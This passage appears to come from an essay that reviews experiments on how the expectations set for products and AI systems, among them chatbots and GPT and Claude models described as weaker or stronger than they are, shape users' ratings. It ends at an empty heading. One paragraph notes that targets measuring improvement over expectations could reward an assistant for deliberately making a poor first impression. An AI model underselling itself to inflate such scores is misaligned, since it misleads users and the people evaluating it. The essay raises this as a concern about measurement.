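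For individual patients, the comparison needs a forecast that accounts for their circumstances. Tolk used the records of 7,071 patients in the Dutch joint-replacement register to build calculators that estimate a person's chance of lasting trouble with stairs, walking, kneeling and other activities. These estimates should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of patients given a 70% chance of trouble should have it. Most of the calculators were reasonably well calibrated. They were less good at identifying which patients would have trouble, especially with kneeling, so one patient who does better than forecast proves nothing about the surgeon. But if hundreds of patients do better than their surgeon told them to expect, the surgeon's forecasts are too pessimistic.

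Even then, the surgeon may be honestly mistaken. *Prognostication and Bioethics* separates foreseeing, a doctor's private estimate of what will happen, from foretelling, what the doctor tells the patient. Doctors underpromise when they foresee accurately but foretell something worse. If the private estimate is itself wrong, the doctor needs better data. A hospital could tell the two cases apart by asking surgeons to write down their estimates before speaking to patients, then comparing those estimates with what the patients heard.

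The hospital would also have to follow the people who decided against surgery. They never fill in a satisfaction survey, so if a gloomy forecast leads patients who would have done well to decline, the survey doesn't record the loss. The average score could even go up, if the patients who go ahead are the ones with the most to gain. This probably did not affect EKSPECT, where only one patient in each group had their surgery cancelled after randomization, but it could matter a great deal if patients heard the forecast before deciding.

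## Two AI systems introduced with modest descriptions

Researchers can test the effect of expectations more easily with software than with surgery, because they can give everyone the same product and change only how they introduce it. Two such experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used AI systems older than today's assistants. In the first, researchers told people the truth about a system that most of them would have overestimated. The second is a more direct test of underpromising than the knee trials, because researchers told some people that a capable chatbot was modeled after a toddler.

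### An email tool that was right half the time

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied a tool that detects meeting requests in email and highlights them, so that the user can click to add the meeting to a calendar. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, built the tool into a copy of the Outlook inbox. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most users.

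They then designed three short introductions. An accuracy gauge showed a half-filled dial and the figure 50%. A set of examples showed four sentences with the tool's decision on each, including one decision that was arguably wrong. It also included an explanation that the tool looks for phrases typical of meeting requests. A slider let people choose between fewer highlights, which would miss some requests, and more highlights, which would include some sentences that weren't requests.

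None of these introductions understated the tool's quality. Earlier marketing experiments had misled people about products, and the researchers wanted to avoid that, both for ethical reasons and because they expected people who kept using a system to eventually find out how good it was.

The first study tested whether the introductions changed expectations. Of the 150 people recruited, 116 passed an attention check. Participants tried the tool on four emails, said how accurate they expected it to be, saw one or more of the introductions and then gave their expectation again. Among those who saw the gauge, average expected accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. Among the rest, who all saw the examples, it rose from 74% to 79%.

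The gauge corrected expectations only about a third of the way. People who had just read that the tool was right half the time still thought it would be right two times in three. The examples made people feel they understood the tool better (5.9 out of 7, against 5.4 without them), but there is no sign that they lowered expectations. The slider mainly gave people a sense of control (5.6 out of 7, against 4.7 without it). Of the three, only the gauge is a clear test of what happens when expectations fall.

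### Why only one version benefited

In the second study, people used the tool for a real task. The researchers recruited 400 people and analyzed answers from 325 of them. Each participant saw one introduction, a combination of introductions, or none, and then dealt with 20 emails.

The tool had two versions, and both handled 10 of the 20 emails correctly. The low-alarm version rarely highlighted a sentence by mistake but missed many real requests. The low-miss version did the reverse. "Acceptance" in the table is the average of people's answers to five questions, including whether they would use the tool and recommend it.

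| | Low-alarm version | Low-miss version |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2 | 8 |
| Missed requests | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy people expected | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy people perceived after use | 58% | 71% |
| Acceptance with no introduction (1–7) | 4.56 | 6.02 |
| Acceptance with one introduction | 5.23 | 5.57 |
| Satisfaction with no introduction (1–7) | 3.86 | 5.85 |
| Satisfaction with one introduction | 4.43 | 5.52 |

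People preferred the version with more false alarms, although the researchers had predicted the opposite because designers generally believe that visible mistakes annoy users most. Users can ignore a mistaken highlight, but after a miss they have to spot the request and enter the meeting by hand. The low-alarm users also seem to have had more requests to handle. Each version caught five real requests, and adding the ones it missed gives 13 for the low-alarm users and only 7 for the others. The extra work may explain some of the low-alarm version's poor ratings.

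The introductions raised acceptance of the low-alarm version by about 0.7 points but did not raise acceptance of the low-miss version. The small drop in the last column is not statistically significant, and those users were already less keen on the tool before they saw an introduction. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the difference to disappointment. The low-alarm version fell 17 points short of the accuracy people expected, so there was more disappointment for a warning to prevent than with the low-miss version, which came within five points.

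This explanation fits the checkout experiment, where people given a posted estimate also reacted more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones. That pattern favors expectation correction over underpromising. The introductions seem to have helped where they softened a disappointment, and nothing suggests they helped by creating a pleasant surprise.

The evidence for satisfaction is weaker than the evidence for acceptance. The paper reports the rise in satisfaction from 3.86 to 4.43 as significant (p = 0.05). But the averages, spreads and group sizes it gives (23 people without an introduction and 58 with one) produce a p-value of about 0.2, so chance could easily explain the rise. The same check on acceptance does give a significant result, but the researchers got that result by splitting the data by version, after a comparison across both versions had shown no significant difference. They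 also had to drop everyone who saw a combination of introductions, because those groups had differed in acceptance from the start.

It is also unclear whether lower expectations caused the gain. Among low-alarm users, acceptance fell between the start and end of the study by 0.81 points with no introduction, 0.29 with the gauge and 0.17 with the slider. Only the slider's benefit was statistically significant, but the groups of 16 to 23 people were too small to show that the slider worked better than the gauge. People may have been more forgiving of a tool they felt they had adjusted themselves, though they probably hadn't changed it, since the researchers had set each version's errors in advance.

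The introductions did not make people noticeably faster or more accurate at the task, so better use of the tool probably doesn't explain the gain. People looked at the introductions for only about 15 seconds on average, so a provider can correct expectations while taking very little of users' time, even if the benefit is uncertain.

### A chatbot modeled after a toddler

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) varied a single phrase in the description of a bot. Participants read that the bot was modeled after, for example, a "shrewd travel executive". They then chatted with it to plan a holiday from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, comparing the options and choosing a hotel and two flights.

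The chatbot was really one of five customer-support workers whom the researchers had hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. The researchers gave the workers a database of hotels and flights. The workers kept their replies neutral and said they didn't have the information when a question went beyond the database. They did not know which description a participant had read. The researchers excluded participants who suspected they were talking to a human.

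The descriptions varied in competence and warmth, which psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. The researchers chose four descriptions from a set that a separate group of people had rated on both: a trained professional travel assistant (competent and warm), a shrewd travel executive (competent and cold), a toddler (incompetent and warm) and an inexperienced teenager (incompetent and cold). A fifth group of participants read no description.

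After exclusions, this first experiment had 140 participants. They rated how usable they expected the chatbot to be, then rated its usability after the chat. The researchers did not ask whether it had been better than expected, an ambiguous question that much of the consumer research relies on. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment, in which 80 people read a description but did not use the chatbot.

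| Average rating (1–5) | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it, without a chat | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Desire to cooperate, without a chat | 1.58 | 2.80 |

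The modest descriptions lowered expectations and raised every rating after use, which is a contrast effect. The service doesn't seem to have differed, since an analysis of the words in the chats found no significant differences between the groups.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent, but their averages suggest a slightly different explanation. On average, even people who had read a flattering description rated the chatbot about half a point higher after using it than they had expected to, and those who had read a modest one rated it 1.6 points higher than expected. The modest descriptions thus turned a small pleasant surprise into a large one. Providers who underpromise hope for this effect, but the email study found no sign of it.

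### How low the description had to be

A second experiment, with 120 people, used five descriptions of increasing competence: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. A sixth group used the chatbot without a description and then chose the description that fitted best. On average, they judged it about as competent as a recent graduate.

That makes it possible to compare an accurate description with an understated one, which was not possible in Cardozo's pen experiment. Intention to adopt averaged 3.45 for the recent graduate, the accurate description, and 4.42 for the toddler. It averaged 3.55 for the young student, a milder understatement, and 3.35 for the trained professional, a mild overstatement. Only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others.

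Desire to cooperate followed a similar pattern. The toddler scored 4.50, while the middle schooler, the next least competent, had the lowest score at 3.52. The difference between the middle schooler and the recent graduate (3.95) could be due to chance, because each group had only about 20 people. Still, the results seem to fit assimilation-contrast theory, in which only a large understatement helps, better than a simple rule that lower expectations are better.

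The chatbot described as a toddler may also have benefited from something other than low expectations. Toddlers can't book flights, so some participants may have taken the description as a joke and liked the chatbot more for it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first experiment's modest descriptions included an inexperienced teenager, and the effect of competence there did not depend significantly on warmth. Participants may also have judged the chatbot by a toddler's standards, as they might call a cheap laptop fast. That could explain a higher usability score, but it less naturally explains why more people wanted to keep using the chatbot.

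Describing the chatbot as warm had a different effect from describing it as competent. People who had read a warm description were more willing to cooperate after the chat (4.23, against 3.85 for a cold one). They also wrote more, about 101 words compared with 82, and spent roughly four minutes longer with the chatbot. Their ratings of its warmth were not significantly higher, so the results only partially support assimilation. They still suggest that a provider who plays down a system's skill has no reason to play down its friendliness too.

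### Fewer people choose the modest system

The 80 people who only read a description had the opposite preference. Their interest in trying the chatbot averaged 3.35 out of 5 when it was described as a trained professional and 1.63 when it was described as a toddler. In the second experiment, where everyone used the chatbot, the toddler description scored more than a point higher.

A modest description can thus improve users' opinions of a system while reducing the number of people who choose to use it. Which effect matters more depends on how much the provider relies on new users rather than returning ones. Ratings measure only the first effect. The researchers assigned each participant a description and paid them to complete the chat, so even people whom the toddler description would have put off tried the chatbot and rated it. In an ordinary market, many of them would not have tried it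 or left a rating.

To get both benefits, Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a description of a competent system, then lowering their expectations as soon as the conversation starts. The chatbot could say that it is still learning and ask for patience, or introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional. The user has already chosen the system by then, so modesty is less likely to drive them away. If the system is likely to make mistakes, the warning corrects the user's expectations. Experienced customer-support workers operated the chatbot in this experiment, so a similar warning would have been closer to underpromising.

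The researchers also looked for the same pattern in real products by having people rate the published descriptions of five social chatbots. These included Microsoft's Xiaoice, which attracted millions of users, and Tay, which the company withdrew after users provoked it into offensive behavior. The descriptions generally suggested a competence somewhere between a recent graduate and a trained professional. Because they all suggested high competence, it can't explain why some chatbots did so much better than others. Tay's description stood out as cold, but one chatbot is very little evidence.

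### Later experiments mostly find no such benefit

Researchers can now run this kind of experiment with a real language model instead of a hidden human. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people a choice between two models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. When they also saw energy labels, which gave the three-star model a B and the five-star model an F, 39.3% chose the three-star model.

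The first figure supports half of the trade-off, since hardly anyone picks the modest option without another reason to. But the satisfaction results were the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Among people who saw the energy labels, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied with it (a median of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and thought its answers were worse. This looks like assimilation, but it isn't proof, because people chose their own model and those who care about energy use may rate things differently.

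Two features of the study may explain why it disagrees with the toddler result. First, three stars is a mild description, and mild understatements had no clear benefit in the metaphor experiment either. Klesel and Messer chose the stars to reflect the real gap between GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o, so three stars was arguably accurate and five an exaggeration. Second, people saw the two models side by side. Someone who picks the three-star model knows they turned down a better one and may still judge their choice against it.

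In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), researchers presented language models as either advanced or basic. The modest description again led to lower ratings, so the choice of model was not the only source of such results.

Other experiments suggest that a description may fail to change expectations, or may change them without affecting the ratings. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some participants that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. Participants still expected the AI, which did not exist, to help them, and a replication confirmed that the negative description had not lowered expectations. The accuracy gauge in the email study had a similar but milder problem. To lower users' expectations, a provider may have to say something much more striking than that the system makes mistakes.

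von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, did manage to change expectations, in the other direction. They told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse had AI support. The students expected to do better with it, but afterwards they rated its usability and the effort it took no differently from those of the same mouse without the claim. Contrast would have lowered the ratings, and assimilation would have raised them. Perhaps neither occurred because people can easily tell how well they are hitting a target with a mouse, although a study of this size could also have missed a small effect.

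*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings like those in the email experiment on a larger sample. Its 418 participants saw the output of an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions. One group learned beforehand that rotating or blurring a photo could change the AI's answer a great deal. Their trust in its individual predictions averaged about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the group that received the least information. The warning may not explain the difference, because the first group had also seen examples of the AI's output. A group that saw examples without the warning fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The cases people saw influenced their judgments more than the introduction did. The study measured trust, not satisfaction, but its results give no reason to think that admitting a limitation makes users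 think less of a system.

Descriptions can also change how a chatbot behaves. The metaphor experiment prevented this by having its workers stay neutral. In 2023, MIT News reported on an experiment in which people used identical mental-health chatbots after reading different descriptions of them. Those who had read a positive description rated the chatbot's advice as more effective. People who believed it cared about them also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly in turn. Negative descriptions had the opposite effect, and the gap grew as the conversation went on. An unflattering description of a modern assistant could therefore lower its ratings partly by making the conversation worse.

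## Language models described as weaker than they are

Morabito and colleagues, in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave participants the same language model but told many of them that it was a better or worse one. Participants then did real work with it, so the experiment tests whether a modest description still affects ratings after people have seen what a modern assistant can do.

The researchers used three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Anthropic models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), and ranked each family from weak to strong. Even the strongest two date from 2025, so all six are well behind today's best assistants.

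Before starting, each participant saw a web page that introduced, by name, a model from the same family as the one they would use. The page gave the model's release year, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, and compared it with the rest of the family. Some participants read about the model they would actually use. The researchers call those who read about a stronger model "oversold" and those who read about a weaker one "undersold".

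The 162 participants, all from the United States, were divided evenly among the nine pairings of real and described model in each family. Each cell of this table combines the two families and represents 18 people.

| Real model | Described as weak | Described as middling | Described as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Accurate | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middling | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold |
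| Strong | Undersold | Undersold | Accurate |

Each person did three tasks with the model's help and had to spend at least five minutes on each. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job at a furniture dealer, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases. The best entry in each task won $10.

GPT-5 then scored the finished work. Each step up in the real model raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description had no detectable effect. So if people who thought they had a weak model gave different ratings, it wasn't because the description made their work worse.

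### Ratings before and after use

Participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a 5-point scale and its intelligence on a 7-point scale. They gave these ratings before the tasks, as predictions, and again afterwards.

| Average expectation | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 |
| Intelligence (1–7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 |

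The modest descriptions mainly lowered expectations of the model's intelligence. Users who read them rated the intelligence they expected about half a point lower than users who read an accurate description, but expected nearly the same usefulness. Overselling hardly raised expectations, and its small effects compared with an accurate description could be due to chance.

After the tasks, users who had been told the model was weaker than it was raised their ratings, and users who had been told it was stronger lowered theirs. The more the description differed from the real model, the more the ratings changed. Users given an accurate description also lowered their ratings slightly. But users who had read the understated descriptions still gave lower final ratings than those who had read the overstated ones.

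It isn't clear how large the remaining gap was. Morabito and colleagues plot how much each group's ratings changed but don't give the average ratings after use, and they tested the difference between groups only before use. At that point the gap was 0.67 points for intelligence and 0.25 for usefulness, and both gaps narrowed after use. If ratings varied as much after the tasks as before, a usefulness gap would need to be at least about 0.23 points to be statistically significant with groups of this size, so the remaining gap probably wasn't significant. For intelligence the threshold is about 0.39 points, which the remaining gap may or may not have reached. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that underselling didn't help than that it did harm.

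The paper describes the first survey as coming before the web page, but it probably has the order wrong. The survey asks about "this chatbot", which makes little sense to someone who hasn't yet been introduced to one. If the survey did come first, the page can't have caused the difference in expectations. The groups would have differed by chance, and a difference in expected intelligence as large as this one would arise that way only about once in a thousand experiments. The order matters because chance differences tend to shrink when people answer the same questions again, which would produce the same pattern of revisions.

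The researchers found no sign that frequent chatbot users relied less on a description, even though these users had their own experience to go on. The same was true of people who felt comfortable with AI.

### Improvement and final level

Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in each person's impression of the model. After every task, participants had said whether the model fell short of their expectations, met them or exceeded them. These answers predicted the change fairly well, with standardized effects of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, so someone whose answers were one standard deviation higher typically revised their impression upwards by about half a standard deviation more. The quality of the finished work had effects of −0.01 and 0.11, neither significantly different from zero.

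The undersold users had the lowest expectations but did not end up with the highest opinion, although these effects, like the correlation of 0.60 in Schiebler's meta-analysis, may seem to support promising less.

The two findings are compatible because the change in a user's rating is a different measure from the final rating. Suppose one user expects a 4 and gives a 5, while another expects a 6 and gives a 5.5. The first user's opinion of the model has risen by a point and the second's has fallen by half a point, but the second user still rates it higher.

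Assimilation should produce this pattern. In the illustrative model, where w is the strength of assimilation, the final impression is P = (1 − w)Q + wE. Subtracting the expectation gives the improvement:

P − E = (1 − w)(Q − E)

Suppose that lowering a user's expectation of a language model by one point lowers their final impression by w points. The improvement from expectation to final impression then grows by 1 − w. If w is 0.5, the improvement is half a point larger and the final impression is half a point lower. For any w between 0 and 1, underselling the model increases the improvement but worsens the final impression.

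P − E and asking people whether the model exceeded their expectations are both measures of disconfirmation, so the effects of 0.47 and 0.50 largely show that the two measures agree. The researchers anticipate this objection and answer that the link isn't automatic, because people gave the two kinds of rating at different times and on different scales. That's true, and the agreement is far from perfect, but it can't show that lower expectations leave people with a better opinion of the model.

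The link was strongest for the letter game, where the effects were 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the job application. The letter game was always the last task before the final ratings, so people may have been rating the last ten minutes more than the whole session.

Underselling the models did little to make them exceed expectations. If "fell short" counts as 1, "met" as 2 and "exceeded" as 3, users given the undersold description averaged 2.11 over the three tasks, and each of the other two groups averaged 1.95. The groups differed significantly only on the letter game, where users given the undersold description averaged 2.37 and those given an accurate one averaged 1.98. On the picture task, all three groups were disappointed.

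The finding that quality made no difference to people's impressions is weaker than it looks, because quality was hard to score. When human raters scored a sample of the work, their scores correlated at about 0.3 both with GPT-5's and with one another's. People disagree about what is funny, and noisy scores make any link between quality and impressions look weaker than it is. Each participant also used only one model, so they couldn't compare its work with a better model's.

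Targets that measure improvement over expectations can reward underselling. If a company surveys its staff before and after they try a new assistant and judges the supplier by how much the scores rise, the supplier can do well by making a poor first impression. Training an assistant on answers to the question "Was this better than you expected?" can have the same effect. In both cases, underselling could raise the score while leaving users' final opinion of the assistant unchanged or lower.

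*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which tested an AI that facilitates group tasks, contains a real example of improvement and final level giving different results. In one of its studies, people who started out reluctant made up 26% of the sample but gave 49% of the low satisfaction ratings, which makes them about 2.6 times as likely as the others to give one. Yet 51% of the reluctant participants finished with a high rating. They ended less satisfied than the enthusiasts but improved more, since the enthusiasts had started high and had little room to rise. The researchers did not manipulate anyone's expectations, so the reluctant participants may just have liked AI less.

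Some of the practical advice in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* confuses the change in people's ratings with their final ratings. The paper warns that overselling an AI tool may lower satisfaction after people start using it, and suggests that an honestly marketed model is more likely to exceed expectations. Both points are about change, but the oversold group's final ratings seem to have been at least as high as the undersold group's. These ratings therefore don't give a reason to avoid overselling, though there are other good reasons, such as helping people choose the right tool.

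### Who got the better models

A low starting score also leaves more room to rise. Users who were told the model was weaker than it is began 2.2 points below the top intelligence score of 7, and users who were told it was stronger began 1.5 points below it. Anyone who starts at 7 can only stay there or go down. Some of the revisions would therefore have appeared even if nobody had noticed that the model differed from its description.

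Undersold users may also have raised their ratings partly because they had better models. Each family had only three models, so the weakest couldn't be undersold and the strongest couldn't be oversold. The table of pairings shows that two-thirds of the undersold users had the strong model and the rest had the middling one, while two-thirds of the oversold users had the weak model. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for this in their analysis of the size of the mismatch, so model quality isn't the whole explanation.

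The imbalance may matter more for two other results, both from the letter game, where the real model had its clearest effect on the quality of the work. First, undersold users said that the model exceeded their expectations, possibly because its phrases were funnier. Second, oversold users sent more messages, which were shorter and came in quicker succession, while undersold users wrote fewer, longer and more collaborative ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the descriptions, but people with a weak model may need to ask again more often, whatever they have read about it.

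For the final gap, the imbalance works in the opposite direction. Undersold users ended up with a lower opinion of models that were better on average. In the illustrative model, the gap in final ratings between the oversold and undersold groups is:

w × (gap in expectations) − (1 − w) × (gap in real quality)

Both gaps in brackets are positive, because the oversold group expected more and the undersold group had the better models, so the second term shrinks the final gap. If the groups had used equally good models, the oversold users' lead would have been larger than the researchers found, or the same if users couldn't perceive the difference in quality at all. The choice of models therefore can't explain why undersold users gave lower ratings, and it may have hidden part of the harm from underselling.

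The same data would allow a cleaner test of the claim in the paper's subtitle, that ratings reflect expectations more than performance. Each column of the table holds 54 people with the same mix of real models, so a difference in final ratings between columns would come from the descriptions or from chance. Comparing the rows in the same way would show how much the real model mattered. The claim depends on which difference is larger, and an analysis of how much people changed their minds can't settle that.

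Other evidence supports the direction of the result. In *From Expectation to Evaluation*, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260 and used short statements to raise or lower expectations of a suggestion. Higher expectations led both people and language models to judge equally good suggestions more favorably, an effect called assimilation.

### Why the toddler description had a different effect

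In the travel-chatbot experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, people who had read a modest description of the chatbot rated it lower than the others did before using it, but higher afterwards. In the experiment with GPT and Claude models, people who had read a modest description gave lower ratings both before and after use. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

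The understatement was much milder than in the travel chatbot experiment. Users who were told the model was weaker than it is still expected a usefulness of 3.96 out of 5, while even people who read a flattering description of the travel chatbot expected a usability of only 3.10. The questions were not identical, but the undersold users seem to have had high expectations, only slightly lower than other people's. Both experiments fit assimilation-contrast theory, in which only a large understatement raises reported satisfaction.

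The descriptions also differed in how easily users could disprove them. One competent reply can show that a chatbot is nothing like a toddler. GPT-3.5 is a real product with a reputation, and a good answer doesn't prove that another model wrote it. The web page also showed users who were told their model was weaker than it was that the same family included better models. They could be pleasantly surprised by their model and still judge it against the better ones, as people who chose a three-star model over a five-star one may have done.

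The tasks also differed. A user can easily check whether a hotel has wifi and fits the budget, but it is harder to judge how funny a phrase is or how persuasive a job application will be, which leaves more room for assimilation. The travel chatbot, which a trained person operated, also exceeded expectations on average, while the language models slightly disappointed even the people who had read accurate descriptions. With the language models, there was therefore less positive surprise for low expectations to magnify.

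The choice of questions may also explain some of the difference. A rating of intelligence describes the product, not the user's satisfaction with it, and the same is true of the low ratings of the understated tape recorder in 1972. But participants in both AI experiments were asked whether the system was easy to use, so the choice of questions can't explain all of it.

Morabito and colleagues asked people whether the system had met their expectations, which Khadpe and colleagues did not. This difference is unlikely to explain why users who were told the system was weaker than it is gave lower ratings. If anything, the question should have drawn their attention to the system being better than they expected.

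My guess is that the size of the understatement matters most, but the experiments changed too many things at once to tell. A useful experiment would give people the same travel chatbot but tell some of them that it was modeled after a toddler and others that it was GPT-3.5.

### Hiding the name or measuring the expectation

Morabito and colleagues recommend holding expectations constant when comparing models by their users' ratings. The simplest way is to hide which model is answering. Users who don't know whether an answer came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-5 can't rate it lower because of the model's name.

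The researchers are particularly concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. They argue that its votes partly measure how well companies manage expectations. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, although some users may recognize a model by its style. Participants in the experiment used only one model and knew, or thought they knew, which one it was. They were more like someone who clicks a thumbs-up in a company's own app, which shows the model's name at the top of the screen.

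Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges need blinding too. Sun and colleagues found that models' judgments shift with expectations, as people's do. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges favored answers labeled as new over answers labeled as old. *Label Effects* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they judged how much to trust a text, and found that they relied heavily on its source label. Language models also paid more attention to the label than to the content, and the researchers warn that training models on human preferences may teach them to rely on labels too. Developers can easily blind an automated judge by deleting the label before giving it the answer.

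Blinding hides what a company says about an assistant, but not what the assistant says about itself. If an answer opens with "I'm not very good at this kind of thing", the remark is part of the answer, and deleting it changes what the rater is rating. Blinded ratings also don't measure how customers will feel about a product with the company's name on it, which may be what the company wants to know.

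The other remedy is to measure expectations alongside ratings. An evaluator could ask users what they expect, ask again after the assistant's opening remarks, and then ask how good the result was. A drop between the first two answers would show how far the assistant had lowered expectations. The evaluator should report the expectation and the final rating separately, because subtracting the expectation from the rating would reward underselling.

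Asking users about their expectations may affect their ratings. An evaluator could test this by asking only a random sample of users and comparing their final ratings with everyone else's.

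## When a lower promise pays, for a firm and for an assistant

A modest description can please a product's users but put off people who haven't tried it, as the toddler description did, so a firm must choose which matters more. Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, modeled this choice for a firm launching a product. The best choice is different for an AI assistant because it usually makes its promises to someone who has already started using it.

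### A model with two periods

In the first period, customers decide whether to try the product. They form an expectation partly from advertising and partly from reviews, tests and reputation, which the model treats as accurate on average:

E₁ = kA + (1 − k)M

Here A is the quality the firm advertises, M is the product's average quality, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight customers give to the advertising. Customers are more likely to make a first purchase when their expectation E₁ is higher.

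A customer who buys then discovers Q, the quality of the particular item they got. Their satisfaction S is:

S = d₀ + d₁(Q − E₁) + d₂Q − d₃(Q − E₁)²

The constant d₀ is the customer's base level of satisfaction, regardless of quality. The constant d₁ measures how strongly the customer reacts to disconfirmation, d₂ how strongly they react to quality itself, and d₃ how fast the pleasure of a surprise tails off as the surprise grows.

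Experience also changes what the customer expects next time:

E₂ = rE₁ + (1 − r)Q

Customers who bought in the first period keep a share r of their old expectation, while people who bought nothing keep all of it. In the second period, a customer is more likely to buy again if S and E₂ are high.

Kopalle and Lehmann estimated most of these quantities from an earlier study of 200 shoppers at a mall. The shoppers imagined needing new tires while traveling and finding only an unfamiliar brand in their size. They stated how long they expected the tires to last, learned the actual mileage (between 20,000 and 60,000 miles) and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. With quality in units of 10,000 miles, the estimates for a customer of average sensitivity were d₀ = 3.40, d₁ = 0.90, d₂ = 0.34 and d₃ = 0.15. Only 30% of the old expectation carried over (r = 0.30).

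If customers give advertising half the weight (k = 0.5), the firm earns the most by making tires that last 37,500 miles on average and advertising them as lasting 45,000. Putting the estimates into the equations gives these results for a customer whose tires last exactly 37,500 miles.

| Advertised life (miles) | Expectation before use | Satisfaction (1–7) | Expectation after use |
|---|---|---|---|
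| 45,000 | 41,250 | 4.32 | 38,625 |
| 37,500 | 37,500 | 4.68 | 37,500 |
| 30,000 | 33,750 | 4.99 | 36,375 |

The exaggeration lowers satisfaction by about a third of a point, and an equally large understatement raises it by slightly less. The firm still does best by exaggerating, because the higher claim brings in more first-time buyers.

When later sales count three times as much as first sales, the firm's profit varies little with its claim. Before any legal costs, it is 7.76 units at a claim of 30,000 miles, 7.85 at 40,000 and 7.84 at 50,000. Even second-period sales don't favor understatement in this example, since they peak at a claim of about 40,000 miles, which is close to the truth. Almost three-quarters of customers buy nothing in the first period, and an understatement leaves them with a low opinion of tires they have never used.

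### When to overstate and when to understate

Kopalle and Lehmann varied the estimates to see how the best claim changes. Exaggerating is more profitable when customers react weakly to surprises, hold on to their old expectations, or are satisfied more or less regardless of quality. It is also more profitable when most of the money comes from first sales, as with a film that people see once. Understating can be optimal under the opposite conditions, especially when most profit comes from future sales.

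A less obvious prediction is that a firm should exaggerate less when customers believe its advertising more. In a simplified version of the model, the firm aims for a particular expectation, and it needs less exaggeration to create that expectation when its advertising is more believable. To make customers expect 41,250 miles from a tire that lasts 37,500, the firm has to claim 45,000 if they give its advertising half the weight in forming their expectations, but 52,500 if they give it a quarter.

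The model includes contrast but not assimilation, because it assumes customers perceive exactly the quality they get. That assumption fits the tire study, in which the researchers told people the mileage. But the study measured people's expectations rather than setting them, and people who expect a lot of a tire may simply be harder to please. Schiebler's drugstore experiment, which set the advance ratings at random, found almost no effect of expectations on satisfaction. If d₁ is much smaller than 0.90, the case for understating is much weaker.

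### Deceptive advertisers and MBA students

Kopalle and Lehmann checked two of the predictions against 627 deceptive-advertising cases that the US Federal Trade Commission won or settled between 1996 and 2002. They graded each case on a four-step scale from misrepresentation to outright scam. They looked up each firm in five business databases to see which ones customers were likely to trust.

Firms missing from the databases accounted for 468 of the cases, about 75%, although the researchers estimate that only 59% of US firms are that obscure. Their deception was also more serious, averaging 2.84 on the scale versus 1.74 for known firms, and every scam came from an unknown firm. This fits the prediction that firms exaggerate more when customers discount their claims. Among 41 cases with satisfaction data, firms whose customers were more satisfied than the industry average had committed more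 serious deception (a correlation of 0.44), as the model also predicts.

The researchers call this evidence circumstantial, and there are simpler explanations. Swindlers rarely stay in business long enough to become well known, and a famous brand has more to lose. The cases also provide no evidence about understatement, because people rarely complain to a regulator when a product is better than advertised.

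In the other test, 111 MBA students said what mileage they would advertise, in each of eight situations, for tires that lasted between 28,000 and 52,000 miles. On average they claimed 42,656 miles, slightly above the midpoint of 40,000. The highest average, 48,860, was for an unknown brand that wanted first-year sales from satisfied customers who relied on advertising and rarely revised their expectations. The lowest, 37,278, was for a well-known brand that wanted long-run sales from dissatisfied customers who also relied on advertising but revised their expectations a lot.

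Students lowered their claim most, by about 5,200 miles, when they wanted long-run sales instead of first-year sales. They lowered it by about 3,600 miles when customers learned quickly from experience. Both changes fit the model, as do smaller ones for brand and satisfaction.

The exception was that students raised their claims by about 2,100 miles when customers relied on advertising, although under the model they should have lowered them. They apparently saw little point in exaggerating to customers who ignored advertising. Kopalle and Lehmann take this as a sign that managers' instincts can be wrong, but the students may have been right if people who ignore modest claims also ignore extravagant ones. The study tested what future managers would do and involved no real tire sales.

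### Padded waits, deliveries and flights

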